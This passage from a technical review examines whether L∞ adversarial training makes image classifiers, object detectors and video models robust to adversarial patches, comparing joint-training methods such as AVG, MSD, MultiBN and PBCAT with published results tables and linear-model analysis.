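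PGDPatch gives the more consistent evidence. It fits each patch to one object, so the patch does not have to work on every photograph. Against this attack, L∞ training raised AP50 by 9 to 25 points across all three detector designs. Each result comes from a single trained detector, but gains on three such different designs are unlikely to be luck.

### Classifiers attacked directly

The clearest evidence for classifiers comes from *On the interplay of adversarial robustness and architecture components* (Croce and Hein, 2022). Croce and Hein attacked ordinary and L∞-trained ImageNet models with 16×16-pixel patches, which cover about 0.5% of the image. The attacker knew the model's weights and could choose both the patch's contents and position.

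Croce and Hein's search for a patch position was unusually thorough. Transformers divide an image into a grid of squares, here 16×16 pixels, the same size as the patch, and earlier studies had mostly placed each patch exactly over one square. Croce and Hein tried all 196 of these positions and another 169 in which the patch straddled four squares. They ran 20 attack steps at every position, then 480 more at each of the 20% of positions with the highest loss. They counted an image as correct only if the model withstood every attempt.

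The table gives accuracy in percent on 1,000 images. DeiT-S is a transformer, ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, and XCiT-S combines features of both.

| Model | Patch, no defense | Patch, L∞ training | Noise of 4/255, L∞ training | No attack, L∞ training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-S | 0.0 | 21.4 | 35.6 | 66.4 |
| XCiT-S | 4.1 | 18.7 | 41.7 | 72.8 |
| ResNet-50 | 1.2 | 14.5 | 36.7 | 68.2 |

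L∞ training added 13 to 21 points under the patch, far too much to attribute to chance with 1,000 images. A weak attack is also an unlikely explanation, since the same attack nearly always defeated the undefended models. These results rule out the strict version of the separate-robustness view.

They also show that the protection is only partial. A patch covering 0.5% of the image still defeated the L∞-trained models on about 80% of images. Their accuracy under the patch was 40% to 60% of their accuracy under the noise used in training.

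Croce and Hein tested four more L∞-trained models, and all seven scored between 14.5% and 21.9% under patches. The models ranked differently under noise than under patches. DeiT-S had the lowest accuracy of the seven under noise but the second-highest under patches, while a modified ResNet-50 reached 44.0% under noise but only 17.1% under patches. A developer who wants protection from patches therefore cannot rely on an L∞ ranking to choose a model.

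Increasing the noise budget for a given model does seem to help. *Patch-Fool* (2022) describes an attack designed for transformers, which fills one or more of the grid squares. The study applied L∞ training with budgets of 2/255 and 4/255 to a small transformer and a small ResNet. Training made both networks more robust to the attack, and the larger budget helped more, though the gains were always smaller than those against noise. The absolute scores are probably too high, because the attack only reduced an ordinary ResNet-50's accuracy to 24%, while Croce and Hein reduced it to 1.2% on a different sample of images.

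Croce and Hein also mapped where patches did the most damage. On L∞-trained models, the loss was highest when the patch covered features that identified the object, but ordinary models showed no such pattern. An attacker may therefore have to cover those features to fool an L∞-trained model, whereas a patch on an irrelevant part of the background can fool an ordinary one.

*Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* (2026) provides some indirect support. It examined attacks whose budgets favor large changes to a few pixels over small changes to many. These attacks generally spread their changes over more pixels against adversarially trained models than against ordinary ones, which the paper takes as a sign of added robustness to concentrated changes. However, a patch attacker has a far larger budget and can succeed even when using it inefficiently.

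### Patches made on other models

Pintor and colleagues tested many more models, but with a much weaker attack. They optimized ten 50×50 patches against three older networks together (AlexNet, ResNet18 and SqueezeNet), each patch designed to cause a different wrong answer, such as "banana" or "cup". They then pasted the patches, shifted and rotated at random, onto 5,000 ImageNet photographs and tested 127 models on the resulting images.

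The next table covers nine models that were not used to make the patches. The share kept is accuracy with the patch divided by clean accuracy, which adjusts for the lower clean accuracy of L∞-trained models. The last column shows how often each model gave the answer the attacker wanted.

| Model | Clean accuracy | With patch | Share kept | Attacker's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet, standard training | 69.7% | 46.9% | 67% | 9.0% |
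| MobileNet, standard training | 73.7% | 54.1% | 73% | 1.7% |
| Inception v3, standard training | 69.6% | 41.2% | 59% | 10.6% |
| ResNet-50 by Engstrom, L∞ training | 62.5% | 49.5% | 79% | 0.5% |
| ResNet-50 by Salman, L∞ training | 64.1% | 48.6% | 76% | 0.3% |
| ResNet-50 by Wong, L∞ training | 53.5% | 38.5% | 72% | 0.3% |
| First model by Yalniz, much more data | 81.3% | 72.6% | 89% | 2.9% |
| Second model by Yalniz, much more data | 83.8% | 77.4% | 92% | 0.8% |
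| Model by Mahajan, much more data | 73.5% | 50.7% | 69% | 10.4% |

On the patched images, the L∞-trained models kept 72% to 79% of their clean accuracy, compared with 59% to 73% for the standard models. The advantage is small, and the ranges overlap. The standard MobileNet also had higher absolute accuracy on these images than any of the three L∞-trained models.

L∞ training helps more clearly against targeted attacks. The patches almost never made an L∞-trained model predict the attacker's chosen class, and that class was among the model's ten highest-scoring classes on only 3% to 5% of images, compared with 14% to 48% for the standard models. The patches still lowered the L∞-trained models' accuracy by 13 to 16 percentage points.

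Training on much more data worked even better for two of three models. The two models by Yalniz and co-workers had no adversarial training, yet they kept about 90% of their clean accuracy, which was much higher to begin with. The model by Mahajan and co-workers kept only 69%, so a large data set does not guarantee robustness.

Across all 127 models, accuracy on patched images mostly rose with clean accuracy. The adversarially trained models were the main exception, with higher accuracy on patched images than expected from their clean accuracy. Pintor and colleagues concluded that robust training helps against patches, though much less visibly than against the noise it was designed to resist.

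These figures measure only transfer, the success of patches made on other models, and the paper presents the benchmark as a quick first check. When Croce and Hein attacked the target models directly, the three L∞-trained models in the earlier table kept only 21% to 32% of their clean accuracy, even though the patches had about a tenth of the area of the benchmark's. Transfer tests may also favor L∞-trained models. The benchmark's patches were made on three networks with standard training, and patches tuned to those networks' weaknesses may work poorly on L∞-trained models.

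### L2, L1 and L0 training

There is little direct evidence on L2 training, because studies of patches have mostly used L∞-trained models. The closest systematic comparison is in *Sparse-PGD* (2024), which studies scattered pixels rather than patches. The attacker can change any 20 pixels, about 2% of a CIFAR-10 image, to any color. The test combined several attacks, each running for up to 10,000 steps, and counted an image as robustly classified only if the model withstood all of them.

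| Training | Models | Accuracy with 20 pixels changed |
|---|---|---|
| No defense | 1 | 0.0% |
| L∞, budget 8/255 | 4 | 5.3% to 6.7% |
| L2, budget 0.5 | 4 | 4.9% to 14.1% |
| L1, budget 12 | 2 | 16.8% to 16.9% |

All ten Lp-trained models did better than the undefended one. The results give no good reason to prefer L2 training to L∞ training. The L2 models seem to have a slight edge, but the models also differ in their networks and training recipes. Two of the recipes have both an L2 and an L∞ version on the same network. The L2 version did better with one recipe (10.2% to 5.9%) and worse with the other (4.9% to 6.7%).

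Robustness to scattered pixels is also a poor predictor of robustness to patches. Croce and Hein tested L∞-trained models against both attacks, allowing the attacker either 100 scattered pixels or a 256-pixel patch. ResNet-50 did better against the patch (14.5%) than against scattered pixels (5.7%), but DeiT-S did slightly better against scattered pixels (24.5%) than against the patch (21.4%). Results for scattered pixels therefore cannot show how well an L2-trained model would resist a patch.

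*Sparse-PGD* tested patches on models with L0 training, which limits only how many pixels change. On CIFAR-10, a 5×5 patch reduced an undefended model's accuracy to 1.7% and an L0-trained model's to 26.7%. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, L0 training raised accuracy under a 14×14 patch from 1.7% to 14.6%. These gains fit the partial-protection view, and they come from a norm other than L∞.

The second gain is smaller than it should have been. A 14×14 patch changes 196 pixels, and the same L0-trained model had scored 61.2% against an attacker who could change any 200. That attacker could have chosen the patch, so the model's true accuracy under 200 changed pixels cannot be much above 14.6%. The scattered-pixel attack evidently failed to find the patches that defeat the model. If the attack used in training also missed them, the model never learned to resist them, even though they were within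 that attack's pixel budget. Models trained on patches of the right size scored much higher, at 55.9% on CIFAR-10 and 39.6% on the ImageNet subset.

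## The view that the two should be trained together

Developers seldom know which kind of attack a deployed model will face, so some researchers argue for training it on both noise and patches. L∞ training protects only partly against patches, and ROA training did little against noise on faces and video. But a model trained on both attacks may be less robust to each than a model trained on that attack alone, and its accuracy on clean images may fall further.

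Li and colleagues add noise to patch training in PBCAT, their training method for object detectors, because they expect it to improve robustness to patches and textures even if attackers don't use noise.

### Three ways to combine attacks

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proposed two simple methods, now usually called AVG and MAX. Suppose a developer wants robustness to several attacks, with sets of allowed changes S₁, S₂ and so on. AVG attacks each image in every way and adds up the losses:

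min over w of E[ Σᵢ max over δ in Sᵢ of L(f(x + δ; w), y) ]

MAX also runs every attack, but it trains only on the one that raises the loss most:

min over w of E[ maxᵢ max over δ in Sᵢ of L(f(x + δ; w), y) ]

If noise raises the loss on an image to 2 and a patch raises it to 5, AVG adjusts the weights to lower the total of 7, while MAX adjusts them to lower only the patch loss of 5. In principle, MAX better matches union accuracy, which also depends only on the worst attack for each image.

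Tramèr and Boneh tested the methods on noise of different norms and on small rotations and shifts, but not on patches. On CIFAR-10, a model trained only on L∞ noise scored 71.0% against that noise, and one trained only on L1 noise scored 66.2% against L1 noise. A single model that matched both would have a union accuracy of at most 66.2%. MAX reached 61.1% and AVG 59.4%, so joint training cost about 5 to 7 points. (They also proved that some trade-off is unavoidable in a simple statistical model.)

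Both methods run a full attack of every kind on every image, so training time grows with the number of attacks. *Learning to Generate Noise for Multi-Attack Robustness* (2020) keeps training time constant by using one randomly chosen attack at a time.

Maini, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, combined the attacks within each PGD step instead. Their method is called multi steepest descent (MSD). At step t, it computes one candidate for each norm p:

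δₚ(t+1) = Projₚ( δ(t) + vₚ(δ(t)) )

Here vₚ is the fixed-size step that raises the loss fastest under norm p, and Projₚ returns the result to that norm's budget. MSD keeps the candidate with the highest loss and starts the next step from there. An attack can therefore begin with an L∞ step and continue with an L1 step, which AVG and MAX do not allow.

On CIFAR-10, MSD had a union accuracy of 47.0% against L∞, L2 and L1 noise, compared with 40.6% for AVG and 34.9% for MAX. On MNIST, MSD again had the highest accuracy, at 58.4%, but MAX (42.1%) did better than AVG (34.9%). Maini and colleagues also found that AVG and MAX were hard to tune, and their results varied widely between training settings.

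Later work has often stayed with Lp norms. *Deep Adversarial Defense Against Multilevel-Lp Attacks* (2024), for example, improves on a method that saves computation by fine-tuning a model. Lo and Patel provide the main comparison of these methods on patches, testing all three on video alongside their own method, MultiBN.

### Separate normalization for each kind of attack

MultiBN is the network that Lo and Patel built on their idea about internal statistics. In place of each batch normalization layer, it has three parallel branches, for clean inputs, Lp attacks and physical attacks. Branch k turns an internal signal a into

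zₖ = gₖ(a − μₖ)/σₖ + bₖ

where μₖ and σₖ are the average and spread for that kind of input, and gₖ and bₖ are a learned scale and offset. All other weights are common to the three branches, so the network grows only slightly.

During training, the developer knows which attack produced each video and can match it to a branch. After deployment nobody knows, so MultiBN includes a smaller network, the selector, that classifies each video as clean, noisy or patched. The selector's scores become three weights, ρ₁, ρ₂ and ρ₃, and each layer passes on the mixture

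ρ₁z₁ + ρ₂z₂ + ρ₃z₃

The weights come from a Gumbel-Softmax function, a smooth approximation to picking the highest score. Developers can train the selector and the classifier together because the smooth function lets the gradient through, which a hard choice would block. The training loss is the classification loss on clean, noisy and ROA videos, plus a tenth of the selector's loss on each.

*Towards Defending Multiple ℓp-norm Bounded Adversarial Perturbations via Gated Batch Normalization* (2020) describes a very similar design for Lp attacks alone. It reports gains of 10 to 20 points over earlier multi-attack defenses on three image datasets.

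### Joint training on video

The table shows Lo and Patel's results on UCF-101, in percent, with the same network and attacks as their single-attack experiments. All the joint methods trained on noise, ROA and clean videos, but not on framing or scattered pixels.

| Training | No attack | PGD noise | ROA | Framing | Scattered pixels | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 89.0 | 3.3 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 8.4 | 0.0 |
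| AVG | 68.9 | 38.1 | 51.4 | 18.5 | 49.6 | 17.3 |
| MAX | 72.8 | 32.5 | 31.0 | 5.8 | 49.4 | 5.5 |
| MSD | 70.2 | 43.2 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 56.0 | 0.7 |
| MultiBN | 74.2 | 44.6 | 58.6 | 44.3 | 53.7 | 34.8 |

An ordinary network trained with AVG can learn a good deal of both kinds of robustness. It scored at least 38% under both noise and ROA, whereas every model trained on a single attack scored below 13% under at least one of the two. However, AVG scored 11 points lower under noise than the model trained on noise alone, and 18 points lower under ROA than the model trained on ROA alone. MultiBN reduced those gaps to 4 and 10 points.

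Joint training also lowered clean accuracy more than training on a single attack did. MultiBN scored 74.2%, 15 points below the undefended model, compared with 78.6% for the model trained on noise and 82.6% for the one trained on ROA. AVG scored only 68.9%, even though Lo and Patel had added clean videos to its training.

MSD, the best method for Lp norms, gave almost no protection against patches. Its scores look like those of a model trained on noise alone, probably because MSD compares attacks one step at a time. In one step, a faint change to the whole frame may raise the loss more than a change to a small rectangle, even if the rectangle would do more damage after several steps. The training attack would then nearly always become noise, and the model would rarely train on a finished patch. Lo and Patel did not test this explanation, but MSD also scored below 7% under ROA in their three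 other comparisons.

The gap in union accuracy between AVG (17.3%) and MultiBN (34.8%) comes largely from framing. MultiBN led by only about 7 points on each of the two attacks used in training. Under framing, AVG scored 18.5%, which capped its union accuracy, while a model trained on ROA alone scored 54.0%. Adding noise to ROA training through AVG therefore seems to have removed most of the protection ROA training gives against framing.

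Results from the other comparisons are below, with the AVG score first and the MultiBN score second.

| Test | No attack | PGD noise | ROA | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCF-101, Wide ResNet-50 | 74.5 / 77.4 | 43.1 / 46.5 | 55.6 / 59.9 | 3.5 / 37.8 |
| HMDB-51, ResNeXt-101 | 39.0 / 51.1 | 14.3 / 22.0 | 17.1 / 23.7 | 1.4 / 5.0 |
| CIFAR-10 images, ResNet-18 | 86.4 / 94.2 | 47.2 / 49.7 | 53.6 / 74.9 | 28.1 / 36.9 |

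MultiBN beat AVG in every comparison, but by varying margins. On HMDB-51, a set of 6,766 videos of 51 actions, MultiBN failed on at least one attack for 95% of the videos. On CIFAR-10, MAX reached a union accuracy of 33.7%, ahead of AVG and 3 percentage points behind MultiBN. The ranking of AVG and MAX thus depends on the data, as Maini and colleagues found with Lp noise.

### The selector as a target

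Lo and Patel also tested each MultiBN branch separately, without the selector. The attacker computed the attack through the same branch that then classified the video.

| Branch | No attack | PGD noise | ROA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 83.7 | 21.3 | 13.5 |
| Lp attacks | 79.0 | 46.4 | 7.7 |
| Physical attacks | 83.0 | 23.5 | 65.6 |

MultiBN's branches share every weight outside the normalization layers, and the shared weights were trained on both attacks. But the Lp branch scored only 7.7% under ROA, little better than the 5.0% of a model trained on noise alone. MultiBN therefore works much like two separate models in one network, and its robustness to both attacks depends on choosing the right branch.

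Using a selector to choose the branch lowers MultiBN's accuracy even when the attacker doesn't target that choice directly. With the correct branch fixed by hand, MultiBN scored 83.7% on clean videos and had a union accuracy of 40.7%. With the selector, those figures fell to 74.2% and 34.8%.

An attacker who could steer a patched video into the Lp branch might do far more damage. Lo and Patel tried to cause this misrouting with an attack that maximized the classification loss plus a multiple of the selector's loss. This attack was weaker than the plain attack, and giving the selector's loss more weight weakened it further. They concluded that it had failed to break MultiBN.

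This is only limited reassurance. The joint attack rewards any mistake by the selector, not specifically the one that would help the attack most. It also has to fool the selector and the chosen branch at the same time, because attacks made for one branch often fail on another. For instance, rectangles computed through the Lp branch left the physical branch with 76.4% accuracy. Five steps, the standard setting in Lo and Patel's experiments, may be too few to solve both problems. MultiBN stayed ahead of AVG when they varied the number of steps in the plain attack, but this does not show that a better-designed attack on the selector would fail.

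The CIFAR-10 results also suggest that the five-step noise attack was weak. Lo and Patel's MSD model scored 93.0% on clean images and 52.7% under noise of 8/255. Maini and colleagues trained a similar network with MSD, which scored 81.1% on clean images and 48.0% under a slightly smaller noise budget when tested with several attacks and ten restarts. Adding clean images to training may have raised Lo and Patel's clean accuracy, but it would not normally also improve robustness.

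### Either attack or both at once

AVG, MAX, MSD and MultiBN all train against a union of threats, in which the attacker may use noise or a patch on each image, but not both. A composite perturbation combines a patch with faint noise across the whole image. The composite attacker is at least as strong, since they can leave out the patch or the noise.

A model can withstand every attack in a union and still fail against a composite. Suppose a linear classifier gives the correct class a lead of 1.0 over the next one. Noise within the budget can cut the lead by 0.6, and a patch can cut it by 0.7. The classifier still predicts correctly under either attack alone, but if the two effects add up, the lead falls by 1.3 and the prediction changes.

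Tramèr and Boneh studied a milder way of combining attacks, in which the attacker divides one budget, giving a fraction β to one attack and 1 − β to the other. In the example, the total damage would be 0.6β + 0.7(1 − β), which is never more than 0.7. They proved that for linear classifiers, mixing two Lp attacks this way gains nothing over choosing the better one. Neural networks behaved much the same, with accuracy on CIFAR-10 falling only from 61.1% to 58.0% when the attacker mixed L∞ and L1 noise. Mixing L∞ noise with rotations and shifts did more damage, lowering accuracy from 65.7% to 56.0%. A patch attacker who adds noise does not have to divide a budget, because the two attacks have separate limits.

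*The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) combined patches with random noise of the kind a poor camera might produce. A ResNet-18's accuracy fell to between 1.6% and 3.4%, depending on the type of noise. For SqueezeNet, a small convolutional network, the attack's success rate rose from 58% with patches alone to more than 75% with noise added. Two transformers kept much of the accuracy they had with patches alone. Random noise can cause errors by itself, so the patches may not be responsible for all of the damage. But noise optimized by an attacker would probably do more harm than random noise.

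### How PBCAT attacks its training images

PBCAT trains on composite perturbations. For Faster R-CNN, the main detector in the study, the procedure is as follows.

1. Choose about half of the labeled objects in the image and place a square patch in the box around each. The position is random but tends toward the center. For a square box, the patch is 40% as wide as the box and covers 16% of its area.
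2. Divide each patch into an 8×8 grid of 64 sub-patches.
3. Compute the gradient of the detector's loss, average its size within each sub-patch, and keep the 32 sub-patches with the largest averages. The mask M has the value 1 in these and 0 elsewhere.
4. Change the values in the patch by 8/255 in the direction that raises the loss, up to a total of 64/255.
5. Update the noise over the whole image in the same way, with a limit of 4/255.
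6. Add both to the image.

The total change is

δ = δₚM + δ_g

where δₚ is the change inside the patches and δ_g is the noise. Li and colleagues vary the position because a detector could otherwise learn to locate an object from its patch. They choose sub-patches with large gradients because changes there should affect the loss most.

The selection also saves computation. Earlier methods search for a good position by trial and error. With n objects, t positions to try and k PGD steps, ROA training would need about n(t + k) passes through the detector for each weight update, or 100 passes for five objects, ten positions and ten steps. PBCAT needs one pass because it uses the same gradient computation to choose the sub-patches, improve the attack and update the weights. Training Faster R-CNN with PBCAT took 44 hours on eight graphics cards, compared with 34 hours for L∞ training.

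### PBCAT compared with L∞ training

Li and colleagues compared PBCAT with the L∞ recipe of Li, Chen and Hu, which starts from the same robust backbone. The table lists AP50 for L∞ training first and for PBCAT second.

| Detector | PGDPatch | AdvPatch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 30.7 → 37.8 | 56.1 → 77.6 | 30.5 → 60.2 | 39.6 → 56.4 |
| FCOS | 26.7 → 27.8 | 29.9 → 58.0 | 30.1 → 55.1 | 17.7 → 26.0 |
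| DN-DETR | 32.0 → 32.7 | 23.5 → 56.3 | 0.0 → 16.8 | 0.1 → 56.8 |

PBCAT improved all twelve results. It added 21 to 33 points under AdvPatch and barely lowered scores on clean photographs of people, where Faster R-CNN scored 95.4 with PBCAT and 95.9 with L∞ training. PBCAT also did much better against the AdvTexture and AdvCaT textures, although its training included neither.

The gains under PGDPatch were much smaller. PBCAT added 7 points for Faster R-CNN but only about 1 point each for FCOS and DN-DETR. Adding patches to L∞ training may therefore help mainly against universal patches, such as those of AdvPatch, rather than patches fitted to a single object. Alternatively, the training patches may have been too faint for FCOS and DN-DETR, since Li and colleagues halved the limit on the patch from 64/255 to 32/255 for those two detectors.

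Li and colleagues tested PBCAT only against patches and textures, not against noise alone or noise combined with a patch. Their results therefore show that training on noise and patches together can improve robustness to patches, but not that the resulting detector withstands both.

### Patches alone, with noise and with gradient selection

To see which parts of PBCAT mattered, Li and colleagues trained versions of Faster R-CNN with some parts of the method removed. They didn't include a version trained on noise alone, but the L∞-trained detector can be used for that comparison.

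| Training | AdvPatch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 37.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Square patches alone | 35.4 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Noise alone (L∞ training) | 56.1 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| Square patches and noise | 72.8 | 24.9 | 19.5 |
| Selected sub-patches and noise | 77.6 | 63.3 | 56.4 |

Under AdvPatch, training on patches alone was useless, and training on noise alone was 21 points better. Training on both added another 17 points. This is the best evidence for the claim that training on noise helps a model learn robustness to patches.

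The detector trained on square patches and noise scored lower against both textures than the one trained on noise alone, with a 20-point gap against AdvCaT. PBCAT overtook L∞ training there only with gradient selection. Li and colleagues conclude that every part of the method contributes, which is true of their own rows but overlooks this drop.

The paper gives two scores for the full method against AdvTexture, 60.2 in the main results and 63.3 in the comparison above. The conference version by Li and colleagues has the same discrepancy. The difference does not affect the conclusion, since both scores are about twice the score for L∞ training.

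Choosing half of the sub-patches at random gave 59.0 under AdvPatch, lower than keeping the whole square, so the gradient matters and not just the broken-up shape. Other settings also affected the score. Keeping 30% of the sub-patches lowered it to 51.3, and keeping 70% lowered it to 63.0. In a version with 16 sub-patches, doubling the width of the training patches lowered it from 78.3 to 63.4, perhaps because large patches hid too much of the objects. Li and colleagues compared these settings using the same attacks as in their main results, which may have inflated the final scores somewhat.

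### Why patches alone did not help

It is surprising that training on patches alone failed, because patch training had worked well on road signs, faces and video and so should have brought a large gain here. The patch-trained detector scored 2 points below the undefended one, but with only one detector trained each way, that gap is too small to show that patch training did harm.

One possible cause is the 64/255 limit. A real patch attacker can turn a mid-gray pixel black or white, whereas a training patch could only make it moderately darker or lighter, which left the object partly visible underneath. The detector may have learned to handle tinted squares but not opaque patches. Each training patch also received only one attack step per weight update, so it was probably weaker than a patch from a full PGD attack. These limits could explain a small gain, but they can't be the whole explanation,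 because the same faint patches were very useful when combined with noise.

The backbone better explains that combination. Li and colleagues started PBCAT from a backbone already L∞-trained on ImageNet, and apparently did the same for the version trained with patches alone. If so, that detector would have begun with some robustness and lost it during training. Li, Chen and Hu had shown how easily this can happen. They L∞-trained detectors with the same kind of robust backbone on PASCAL VOC and attacked them with noise of 8/255. AP50 was 32.2 when the backbone trained at a tenth of the normal learning rate, 30.0 when it was left unchanged, and 21.2 at the full rate, which was close to the 18.3 to 20.0 with ordinary backbones and the same optimizer.

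Those detectors lost robustness even though their training still included noise. Training on patches alone would do nothing to preserve the backbone's robustness to noise, although the slower rate, which PBCAT probably also used, would limit the loss. Part of the 37-point gain from adding noise may therefore come from preserving what the backbone had already learned. Noise would still be useful, but mainly for maintaining the protection from L∞ training, not for helping the model learn more from the patches.

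Preservation cannot explain the whole result, because training on patches and noise together scored 17 points higher under AdvPatch than training on noise alone. Two experiments could separate the two effects, but Li and colleagues report neither. One would train on patches with the backbone frozen. The other would repeat the comparison from an ordinary backbone, with patches that use the full range of pixel values.

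## Does limiting small changes everywhere limit a large change in one place?

L∞ training has made several classifiers and detectors more robust to patches, even though most patches lie far outside the noise budget. A linear classifier can illustrate how this could happen, because its weights determine its response to changes of any size. The calculations below are illustrations, not published findings, but their predictions can be compared with results for deep networks.

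### Noise and patches in a linear classifier

A linear classifier scores each class by multiplying each pixel value by a weight and adding up the products. Let m be the margin, the correct class's lead over a rival class on a given image. Let w be the correct class's weights minus the rival's. A change δ to the image shifts the margin by w·δ, the sum of each weight difference times the change in its pixel value.

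An L∞ attacker does the most damage by moving every value by ε in the harmful direction. This lowers the lead by ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. Ignoring the limits at black and white, the classifier withstands the noise only if

m > ε‖w‖₁

A patch attacker can move each covered value by at most r. If the patch covers a share s of the total weight, it lowers the lead by at most r·s·‖w‖₁. A classifier that withstands the noise therefore also withstands the patch whenever

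s ≤ ε/r

If the weights are spread evenly, s is the patch's share of the image area. With r = 1 and ε = 4/255, the limit is 1.6% of the image, or a 28×28 patch in a 224×224 image. Over a mid-gray background, where r is 0.5, the limit doubles to 3.1%, or about 39×39.

To withstand L2 noise, the classifier's lead m must exceed ε‖w‖₂, where ‖w‖₂ is the Euclidean length of the weights. If all n weights have the same size c, then ‖w‖₂ is c√n, and a patch covering k values lowers the lead by at most r·c·k. The patch is therefore harmless if k ≤ ε√n/r. With ε = 3, r = 1 and the 150,528 values of a color image, k can be about 1,164, which is 388 pixels or a patch of about 19×19.

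Limiting the effect of small changes everywhere can therefore limit the effect of a large change in one place, but only if that place is small and has no more than a proportionate share of the weight.

### Area and contiguity

Lo and Patel's video experiments fit the assumption of even weighting surprisingly well. Under that assumption, their 100 scattered pixels, which cover 0.8% of each frame, should do about half the damage of the 4/255 noise used in training. The 30×30 rectangle, which covers 7.2%, should do 4.6 times as much damage as the noise, and the 10-pixel border about 21 times as much. The L∞-trained model's accuracy falls in the same order, from 67.1% under scattered pixels to 0.6% under the border.

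Area may therefore matter as much as contiguity in explaining why L∞ training resisted the scattered pixels but not the rectangle. In a linear classifier, contiguity matters only because it restricts which values the attacker can change.

However, the scattered pixels were in random places. When Croce and Hein let an attacker choose 100 pixels in an ImageNet photograph, 0.2% of the image, an L∞-trained ResNet-50 scored 5.7%. Their 16×16 patch covered 0.5% of the image, a third of the area that the linear calculation allows, yet it did more damage than the noise on all three networks in their main comparison. Limiting the attack to a small area evidently doesn't protect a network when the attacker can pick the most sensitive part of the image.

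Splitting a patch into pieces while keeping the total area fixed separates the effect of contiguity from that of area. *Filtered-ViT* (Khanal, Faid and Narayan, 2025) compared one larger patch with several smaller ones on ImageNet. The table gives robust accuracy in percent, first for the single patch and then for the separate 1% patches.

| Total area | Filtered-ViT | Smoothed-ViT | ECViT | ResNet-50 |
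|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2%, one patch or two | 46.7 / 51.9 | 40.1 / 42.5 | 32.5 / 35.1 | 28.6 / 29.7 |
| 3%, one patch or three | 40.2 / 48.4 | 38.4 / 39.9 | 27.0 / 29.8 | 21.1 / 23.5 |
| 4%, one patch or four | 36.7 / 46.3 | 35.3 / 31.2 | 24.7 / 23.2 | 20.1 / 18.3 |

For the last three models, splitting the patch changed accuracy by at most about 4 points, and not always in the same direction. Filtered-ViT did better against separate patches, probably because its filter removes small disturbances more easily than large ones.

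These results suggest that total area matters more than whether the attacker uses one piece or several. But the comparison is indirect, because none of the models had adversarial training, all of them classify an image from fragments of it, and the patches were in the corners. Even a 1% patch is about 22×22 pixels, so the test does not show what happens when an attack is split into single pixels.

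### Concentrated weights

Uneven weights can remove the protection. Suppose a linear classifier's absolute weights sum to 100 and the correct class leads by 2. Worst-case noise of 4/255 on every pixel lowers the lead by 1.6, however the weights are distributed. With even weights, a patch that changes 1% of the pixels by their full range lowers the lead by 1, so the prediction stays the same. If those pixels carry 5% of the weight, the patch lowers the lead by 5 and changes the prediction.

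In the extreme case, all of a classifier's weight is on one pixel value, and changing that value by slightly more than ε could be enough to change the prediction. L∞ robustness alone therefore gives no guarantee against a full-range patch of any size. L2 robustness at 3 guarantees resistance to changes in any three pixels, because those changes have an L2 norm of at most 3.

A much milder concentration of weight would explain the damage from the 16×16 patch. In a linear classifier, the patch would match the 4/255 noise if the pixels it covered held about three times their even share of the weight. That is plausible, since the object often fills only part of a photograph and the attacker tried 365 positions.

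L∞ training may itself concentrate weight on fewer pixels. Noise damage is ε‖w‖₁, so training favors weights with a small absolute sum. Suppose two pixels help to identify a class, with signals of 0.5 and 0.4. A classifier can produce a lead of 1 by putting a weight of 2 on the stronger pixel or weights of about 1.11 on both. The absolute sums are 2 and 2.22, so L∞ training favors the single-pixel solution. An attacker can erase that classifier's lead by changing the pixel by 0.5, while the same change would remove only 0.56 of the lead under the even weights.

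A deep network has no fixed list of weights from pixels to classes, but its input gradient plays a similar role for small changes. *Structured Gradient-based Interpretations via Norm-Regularized Adversarial Training* (2024) derives the approximation

max over δ of L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + ε‖∇L(x)‖₁

where ∇L(x) is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. L∞ training thus acts roughly like a penalty on the absolute sum of the gradient. *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training* (2018) had already proved for one-layer models that L∞ training tends to make predictions depend on few inputs.

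Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, extended the theory to two-layer networks. Their theorem covers a close variant of adversarial training and assumes unlimited data, very wide networks and a vanishingly small noise budget. They also measured a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. In both, L∞ training lowered the sum of the gradient's absolute values and left more of those values close to zero. L2 training did not increase sparsity on the index they used, which suggests the effect is specific to L∞ noise.

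Whether sparse gradients help a patch attacker depends mostly on whether the important pixels cluster. If they are scattered evenly across the image, a patch covers only its share of them. *Releasing Inequality Phenomena in L∞-Adversarial Training via Input Gradient Distillation* (Chen, Dong and Xie, 2023) measured how concentrated importance is among single pixels and among square blocks of pixels. It used the Gini index, which is 0 when every part of the image matters equally and approaches 1 when a single part dominates. For a ResNet-18 on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, L∞ training raised the index from 0.544 to 0.933 for pixels and from 0.328 to 0.565 for blocks, the kind of concentration that a patch can exploit.

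The L∞-trained network also did worse than an ordinary one when an attacker covered the most important areas of an image with a plain color or added strong random noise to its most important pixels. On CIFAR-100, which has much smaller images, L∞ training helped against both attacks.

Chen and colleagues then trained a network on L∞ noise while steering its gradient direction toward that of an ordinary network. At the strongest setting, the single-pixel index fell from 0.933 to 0.694, while accuracy under L∞ noise fell only from 33.3% to 31.2%. The method also reduced the error rate from about 70% to about 10% under strong noise on important pixels, and from 40.8% to 24.2% under plain-color occlusion.

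This is good evidence that concentration makes L∞-trained networks vulnerable to local changes, because the method changed the concentration but hardly changed the total size of the gradient. It is weaker evidence about patches, because the index for blocks fell only from 0.565 to 0.532. Important pixels still clustered in a few regions, and an optimized patch could exploit those regions better than a plain color can.

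A smaller total gradient may explain why L∞ training helps against patches even if it concentrates the gradient. Chen and colleagues found that L∞ training reduced the gradient's absolute sum to about 2% of its ordinary value. A region could therefore hold several times its former share of the gradient and still respond much less to a patch than before. The net benefit is probably smaller than this suggests, because L∞-trained networks also tend to have smaller margins, and the paper does not report margins.

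### Changes far beyond the training budget

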